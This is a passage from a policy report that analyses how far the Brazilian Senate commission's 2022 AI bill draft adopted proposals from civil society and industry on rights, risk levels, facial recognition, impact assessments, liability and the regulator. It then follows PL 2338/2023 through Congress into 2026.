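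Business groups gave several reasons for a lighter law. Andriei Gutierrez of camara-e.net, a digital economy association, said that the LGPD might be the wrong model because AI was a technology and not a fundamental right. Much AI uses no personal data, as when a machine detects whether a tomato is ready to pick. He considered PL 21/2020 a good starting point. He wanted the law to name the broad risks and regulators to decide later which uses were dangerous and how far safeguards reduced the danger. As an example, he said that an aeroplane largely flies itself, but the autopilot does not have to be banned because two pilots supervise it.

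Rony Vainzof of Fecomercio, a federation of commercial businesses, proposed what he called regulated self-regulation. The law would set minimum standards, industry bodies would write codes for each sector, and public authorities would approve them and check that they worked. This is better than the purely voluntary ethics that Zanatta criticised, because it keeps a public authority in charge and uses the knowledge of people who work with the systems.

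Vainzof also favoured responsive regulation, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves to harsher measures if a company does not cooperate. He argued that this costs less than constant policing and creates less distrust. Zanatta, who spoke just before him, had warned against importing the idea uncritically. The approach relies on outside groups to notice breaches and put pressure on companies and regulators, but in Brazil many such groups were short of money, public universities had funding problems, and corporate lobbying was strong. Vainzof did not address these problems in his statement.

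Vainzof's own examples partly support Zanatta. An Italian authority fined a food-delivery company 2.5 million euros after its system shut couriers out of work without a proper way to contest the decision. A Hungarian authority penalised a bank that used AI to judge customers' emotions from their voices. Both cases show that existing regulators can deal with AI, as Vainzof wanted, but the regulators did so by imposing penalties.

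### Liability for damage

Gallindo recommended that the commission consider the LGPD's liability rules, which he described as a modified form of fault-based liability. Yamaji also preferred fault-based liability, possibly with the burden of proof reversed so that the company would have to show it had acted properly.

The coalition's members objected to PL 21/2020's general rule of fault-based liability. Saraiva called the bill's model reckless at best, and Fernandes called it anachronistic. CDR's written paper made the same objection. Fernandes suggested an intermediate system in which the burden of proof would shift with the circumstances. That is not very far from Yamaji's position, so the banks and at least one coalition member were closer on liability than they might appear.

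Two law professors with no stated role in the coalition supported its criticism. Caitlin Mulholland of the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro said that victims would struggle to prove fault inside a system they could not examine. Anderson Schreiber of the State University of Rio de Janeiro pointed out that the Civil Code already imposes liability without fault for unusually risky activities. He also opposed a single rule for every use of AI, just as he would oppose one for every use of medicine. The speakers with ties to Data Privacy Brasil did not discuss liability in their opening statements.

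### Who should enforce the law

The coalition and the business groups held surprisingly similar views on the choice of regulator. Saraiva opposed creating a new authority for every new technology, partly because of the cost, and thought better-trained courts could handle breaches. She preferred a council with equal representation for government, business, civil society and academia, and enough independence to put its decisions into effect. She did not want to attach it to the data protection authority, whose field was too narrow, or to CGI.br, which already had enough work.

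Gutierrez and Vainzof also wanted existing regulators to do most of the regulating, with a council to coordinate them. Gallindo had proposed an advisory council modelled on CGI.br. The main disagreement was therefore about what these bodies would enforce. Industry wanted broad standards that regulators could adapt to each sector, while Saraiva wanted duties and sanctions in the law itself.

Zanatta called for polycentric regulation, in which several connected bodies share the work. Fernando Filgueiras, a political scientist on the panel, had used the same term mainly for state agencies. Under his model, for example, the competition authority would deal with algorithms that fix prices, and the Ministry of Justice with AI in public security. Zanatta gave a larger role to research centres, public-interest groups and coalitions such as CDR.

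He said that several problems were more important than the choice of authority. Brazil needed to fund research, and to direct money from its existing fund for collective rights towards this kind of work. Affected groups needed formal ways to take part in impact assessments. Prosecutors and specialised organisations could investigate together, and both needed the skills to audit a system. These proposals address a weakness in regulation, because a regulator often depends on outsiders to discover problems. But they do not specify who would fine a company or order it to stop.

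Frederico Quadros D'Almeida, the legislative consultant who sat on the commission, saw a problem with relying on existing bodies. A medical regulator might accept too much loss of privacy in return for better treatment, and the same could happen in public security. This objection applies to Filgueiras's example, because a ministry that wants effective policing would be judging the tools the police use. Outside scrutiny of the kind Zanatta proposed would help only if the ministry had to respond to it.

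Bioni asked the panel whether decentralised regulation was compatible with a new authority and, if so, how the law should divide powers among regulators. He cited the LGPD as a precedent. It created a data protection authority and a council with members from different sectors, and was meant to separate the authority's work from that of other bodies, such as consumer protection agencies.

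## How far did the commission's draft adopt the proposals?

The commission adopted most of the proposals at least in part. Its draft has enforceable rights, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems and fines, all of which PL 21/2020 lacked. It does less to meet Data Privacy Brasil's request, made in both 2021 and 2022, to involve the people a system affects. It also stops short of the permanent ban on police facial recognition that CDR's members wanted.

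The table compares the main proposals with the 45 articles of the draft, which the Senate published in the commission's final report. Some proposals came from Data Privacy Brasil's 2021 technical note and others from speakers at the hearings.

| Subject | Proposal | Commission's draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Informational self-determination (2021 note) | Art. 2, VIII | Adopted |
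| Principles | Precaution and prevention as separate principles (2021 note) | Art. 3, XI combines them | Partly adopted |
| Rights | Explanation of automated decisions (Monteiro) | Arts. 5 and 8 | Adopted |
| Rights | Human intervention (Saraiva of IP.rec) | Arts. 10 and 11 | Adopted |
| Risk levels | Classification of systems by risk (Gomes; a suggestion in the 2021 note) | Arts. 13, 17 and 18 | Adopted |
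| Prohibitions | Irreversible harm as a sign that a use should not go ahead (Fernandes of IP.rec) | Art. 14 bans three uses; Art. 18 makes irreversibility a criterion for adding more | Partly adopted |
| Facial recognition | Ban in public security (CDR members) | Art. 15 sets conditions | Partly adopted |
| Impact assessment | Compulsory for high-risk systems (2021 note) | Art. 22 | Adopted |
| Impact assessment | Participation of affected people (2021 note, Zanatta) | Arts. 24 and 25 | Partly adopted |
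| Impact assessment | Publication (2021 note) | Arts. 26 and 43, conclusions only | Partly adopted |
| Public bodies | Published impact report for every system (2021 note) | Arts. 21 and 22 | Partly adopted |
| Public bodies | Consultation before adopting any system (2021 note) | Art. 21, I, high-risk systems only | Partly adopted |
| Public bodies | No business secrecy against audits (2021 note) | No such rule | Not adopted |
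| Liability | No general rule of fault-based liability (CDR) | Art. 27 | Adopted |
| Regulator | Council with several sectors represented (2021 note, Saraiva) | Arts. 32 to 34 provide for a central authority | Not adopted |
| Penalties | Sanctions in the law itself (Saraiva) | Art. 36 | Adopted |

### Principles and rights

Article 2 puts human-centredness and human rights first among the law's foundations and innovation sixth, roughly the order Data Privacy Brasil had proposed. The organisation had less success in separating precaution from prevention. Article 3 groups them with the "mitigation" of systemic risks, although Gomes had objected to that word at the hearings.

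The rights are a much bigger change from PL 21/2020. Article 5 gives people affected by AI six rights: prior information, explanation, contestation, human participation, non-discrimination and privacy. People could enforce them before public authorities or in court, individually or as a group.

The right to an explanation would apply at every level of risk. Anyone affected could ask, free of charge, for the logic and main factors behind a result, and the data used. The answer would be due within 15 days, or 30 in a complicated case. To contest a result or ask for human review, a person would need to show that it had relevant legal effects or significantly affected their interests.

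The draft's rules on explanations are close to what Monteiro had described, except on the balance with trade secrets. Article 8, on explanations, does not mention secrecy, but Article 20 protects it when companies provide information for interpreting the results of a high-risk system. A company that wanted to refuse an explanation would probably have relied on Article 20, and the courts would have had to decide whether that article allowed the refusal.

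The draft also addresses both problems Pinheiro had raised about human review. The right to review covers recommendations as well as decisions, so an employee's formal approval would not remove it. If human review is demonstrably impossible, the operator must reconsider the case by another effective means. Article 11 is stricter about decisions that could endanger life or have irreversible effects, and requires that people be meaningfully involved and make the final decision.

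### Risk levels and facial recognition

Providers would have to classify every system before releasing it. Article 14 bans systems that induce harmful behaviour through subliminal techniques or by exploiting the vulnerabilities of a particular group. It also bans public authorities from using universal scores of people's behaviour or personality to control access to goods and services in an illegitimate or disproportionate way. Article 17 lists 14 high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, medical diagnosis and border control. The regulator could add to both lists after a public consultation.

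The 2021 note had left "high risk" undefined, so the list would have spared small developers some guesswork. The weak point was that providers classified their own systems. The regulator could reclassify a system and punish a false assessment, but private companies only had to send it their assessments if they had classified their systems as high-risk. A company that wrongly chose the lower category could therefore keep its assessment to itself until somebody complained.

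Facial recognition is the hardest item in the table to mark. Article 15 would allow the police to use continuous remote biometric identification in public places only if a specific federal law permitted it and a judge authorised it for an individual criminal case. The permitted purposes would be prosecuting crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years, finding victims or missing people, and responding to crimes in progress. The commission attributed these restrictions to the dangers that several written contributions had pointed out.

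Article 15 would have worked as a ban until Congress passed such a law. But CDR's members wanted a permanent ban, and the article instead sets out how to permit the technology. This is closer to Gallindo's personal view that a judge could authorise it. The two-year threshold is also low enough to include ordinary theft.

Article 21 also requires public bodies to issue rules protecting people's rights before using any biometric system. It bars them from processing data on race, colour or ethnicity unless a law expressly allows it. The ban could prevent some racial profiling, but it could also stop a police force from checking whether its system makes more mistakes with black faces, a check the same article seems to require.

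### The impact report, clause by clause

Data Privacy Brasil's detailed 2021 proposal and the commission's draft both make an impact assessment compulsory for high-risk systems. The proposal required the assessment before deployment, but Articles 22 to 26 of the draft set no such deadline. The draft requires providers to classify a high-risk system and prepare its technical documentation before release. The commission probably assumed that the impact assessment would also be ready by then, but a company could argue that the draft doesn't require this.

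The commission added most on **procedure**. Article 24 sets out four stages: preparation, understanding the risks, mitigating them and monitoring. Assessors must record the known and foreseeable risks, the benefits, the probability and gravity of harm, the system's logic, the results of tests and the risk that remains after mitigation. This is more thorough than the 2021 definition. Data Privacy Brasil also wanted the report to cover the categories of personal data involved and where the data came from. The draft did not require assessors to record this information, though affected people could obtain it under Articles 7 and 8.

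The assessors would need technical, scientific and legal knowledge, as well as functional independence. The regulator could decide when they had to come from outside the company, which partly met Zanatta's request for independent scrutiny. They would have to update the assessment throughout the system's life. If a company discovered an unexpected risk to people's rights after release, it would have to tell the regulator and the people affected immediately.

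The draft also applies precaution to assessments. If a system could cause irreversible harm, assessors must consider even "incipient, incomplete or speculative" evidence. This partly answers the question Gomes left open about inconclusive studies, but Article 24 does not specify when weak evidence should stop a project. Article 21 sets a clearer rule for public bodies, which must stop using a system if they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks that the assessment identifies.

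The draft's rule on **publication** is clearer than the 2021 wording but narrower. Article 26 makes the conclusions of impact assessments public without a request, and Article 43 creates a public database for them, though companies could still withhold trade secrets. The conclusions must cover the system's purpose and context, the measures against risk and the risk that remains, and any participation by affected groups. They need not include test results, so a company could report a small remaining risk of discrimination without publishing the figures behind it.

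The commission weakened participation most. The 2021 wording required every report to cover it, whereas Article 24 only allows the regulator to require participation, depending on the risk and the size of the company. Article 25 does require updates to include a consultation of interested parties, though it may be a simplified one. People would therefore be sure of a say once a system was in use, but not during design, when developers could change it most easily. The commission wrote in its explanatory statement that risk should be the product of public deliberation, but these articles do not ensure that.

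### Public bodies

The 2021 note had extended the full assessment to every public system, but the commission reserved it for high-risk systems and required public bodies to publish the preliminary classification of all the others. It made a similar compromise on consultation, requiring a public hearing only before a high-risk use. These limits are reasonable for minor uses, but citizens may learn very little from a preliminary classification about whether a system is delivering the promised gains.

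Article 21 also requires public bodies to record who used a high-risk system and why, to use representative data, and to have an official explain and review decisions. It omits the staff training and audits that Data Privacy Brasil proposed.

### Liability and enforcement

The draft adopted most of CDR's proposals on liability. Victims of high-risk or banned systems would not have to prove fault. For all other systems, the law would presume fault unless the company disproved it, which is close to midway between the positions of Fernandes and Yamaji, the banks' representative. Victims could still face difficulties, because the provider and the operator of a high-risk system would each be liable only in proportion to their part in the damage, and someone would have to work out those shares.

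Under the draft, the executive would designate the central regulator, which could be an existing body. A permanent forum would connect it with sector regulators. The draft creates no council for business, civil society and academia, although Data Privacy Brasil, Saraiva and several business representatives had favoured a council of some kind. It also does not guarantee the regulator's independence from the government. This is a serious gap because the regulator would have to supervise ministries and police forces.

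The draft's penalties fill the largest gap in the 2021 proposals. The regulator could fine a company up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per infraction, and could suspend a system temporarily or permanently. It could therefore penalize a company for a missing impact report even if nobody went to court.

The draft also contained some provisions that favoured business. Companies could write codes of practice and submit them to the regulator for approval, much as Vainzof had suggested, and the regulator would count following a code in their favour when setting a penalty. The regulator could also simplify some procedures for small companies and start-ups, and authorise regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision.

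### The sources the commission credited

In its explanatory statement, the commission credits the hearings, the international seminar and the written contributions, but names no organisation that took part. It justifies the section on impact assessment by citing the tool's importance in American and European regulation. It takes its definitions of discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism. The commission also had a study of regulators in more than thirty OECD countries.

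The statement does not mention the European Union's proposed AI Act of April 2021, but parts of the draft follow it closely. The bans in Article 14 resemble those in the European proposal, and the high-risk list covers many of the same fields. The clearest case is Article 20, on human oversight. It lists five things that supervisors of a high-risk system must be able to do, from noticing anomalies to interrupting the system, and the European proposal lists the same five in the same order.

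The draft also clearly borrows from other texts. The first principle in Article 3, on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, is also the first in the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI. The limits on fines come from the LGPD.

The European proposal explains the impact assessment less completely. It required risk management and a public database of high-risk systems, but no separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Several speakers at the commission's seminar had warned against simply copying foreign rules, and the commission did not do so. The draft's emphasis on racism and structural inequality, for example, reflects Brazilian conditions.

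### PL 2338/2023 and the coalition's criticism

*Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) reproduced the draft almost unchanged, with the same 45 articles in the same order and corrections to wording and numbering. One small edit could have had a legal effect. In the criteria for adding uses to the lists, potential for "material and moral" damage became "material or moral", so either kind would be enough.

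CDR published a letter supporting the bill in June 2023. A more critical assessment, prepared for CDR by Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) at LAPIN, followed in August. They welcomed the combination of risk-based and rights-based regulation and thought the bill more responsible than its predecessors, but they wanted more work on facial recognition, public security, the regulator and excessive risks. These were largely the subjects on which the commission had not gone as far as CDR wanted.

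Azevedo and colleagues also wanted the law's foundations to include the protection of children, older people, disabled people and other vulnerable groups. They proposed a new principle under which the law would presume that any individual facing an automated decision was the weaker party, while a company would have to show in each case that it was the weaker party. They also proposed deleting the principle of traceability because readers could confuse it with the tracing of private communications.

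The draft mentions general-purpose AI only to require that providers include its intended uses in their preliminary assessment. Timing was partly responsible, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day before the commission approved its report. By August 2023, the coalition's note had a chapter on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content).

### The bill since 2023

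A committee of senators then rewrote the bill, with Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. According to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill's passage, the full Senate approved the new version on 10 December 2024, with four senators recorded against. The same vote archived PL 21/2020.

A week earlier, Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) had backed the text Gomes presented on 28 November. The organisation thought the text sought to balance innovation and fundamental rights, and it wanted to keep the risk-based approach. It regretted setbacks to workers' rights and to workers' constitutional protection against automation.

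The organisation was also worried about industry lobbying, and objected to attempts to delete the copyright chapter, exempt more development and prototyping from impact assessment, and remove a rule on algorithms that hold people's attention online. Gomes revised the text again on 3 and 5 December, so this statement is not an endorsement of everything the Senate passed.

The Senate kept the combination of risks and rights but narrowed the rights that apply to every system. The new Article 5, which Data Privacy Brasil quoted in its September 2025 document for the Chamber, guarantees information, privacy and non-discrimination whatever the risk, while the commission's draft listed six rights. The practical loss is smaller than it looks, because the draft had already limited contestation and human review to decisions with significant effects. The main change is that the right to an explanation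 no longer applies to every system.

Data Privacy Brasil asked the Chamber to add a right to object to the use of personal data for training AI. It complained that X, LinkedIn and Meta had started using their users' data by default, relying on "legitimate interest", a ground for processing under the LGPD. It also wanted a definition of vulnerable groups, and due process where the bill exempts national defence. On disinformation, it found that the bill lacked mandatory labels for content modified by AI.

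Four years after the technical note, Data Privacy Brasil was still seeking changes to how companies should carry out impact assessments. It wanted the law to set out a fuller procedure and sector regulators to lose the power to make their own procedural rules.

The bill has moved slowly in the Chamber. Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025) created a special committee in April 2025, with 33 full members plus one rotating seat. Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) names Canziani, who had rewritten PL 21/2020, as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, and schedules hearings from June to September. The committee was still gathering views on 24 November, when it held a seminar in Fortaleza. Carneiro and Fernandes summarised the seminar for its members in *Informação Técnica*.

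Ribeiro was still writing his report in June 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, wanted an understanding with the Senate before any vote. In July the vote was postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

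On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The Chamber had apparently not voted by early December. Prado's *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (2026), an article mainly about a separate bill on digital markets, still described Ribeiro as the AI bill's rapporteur on 27 November and reported that he favoured more flexible obligations for the industry.
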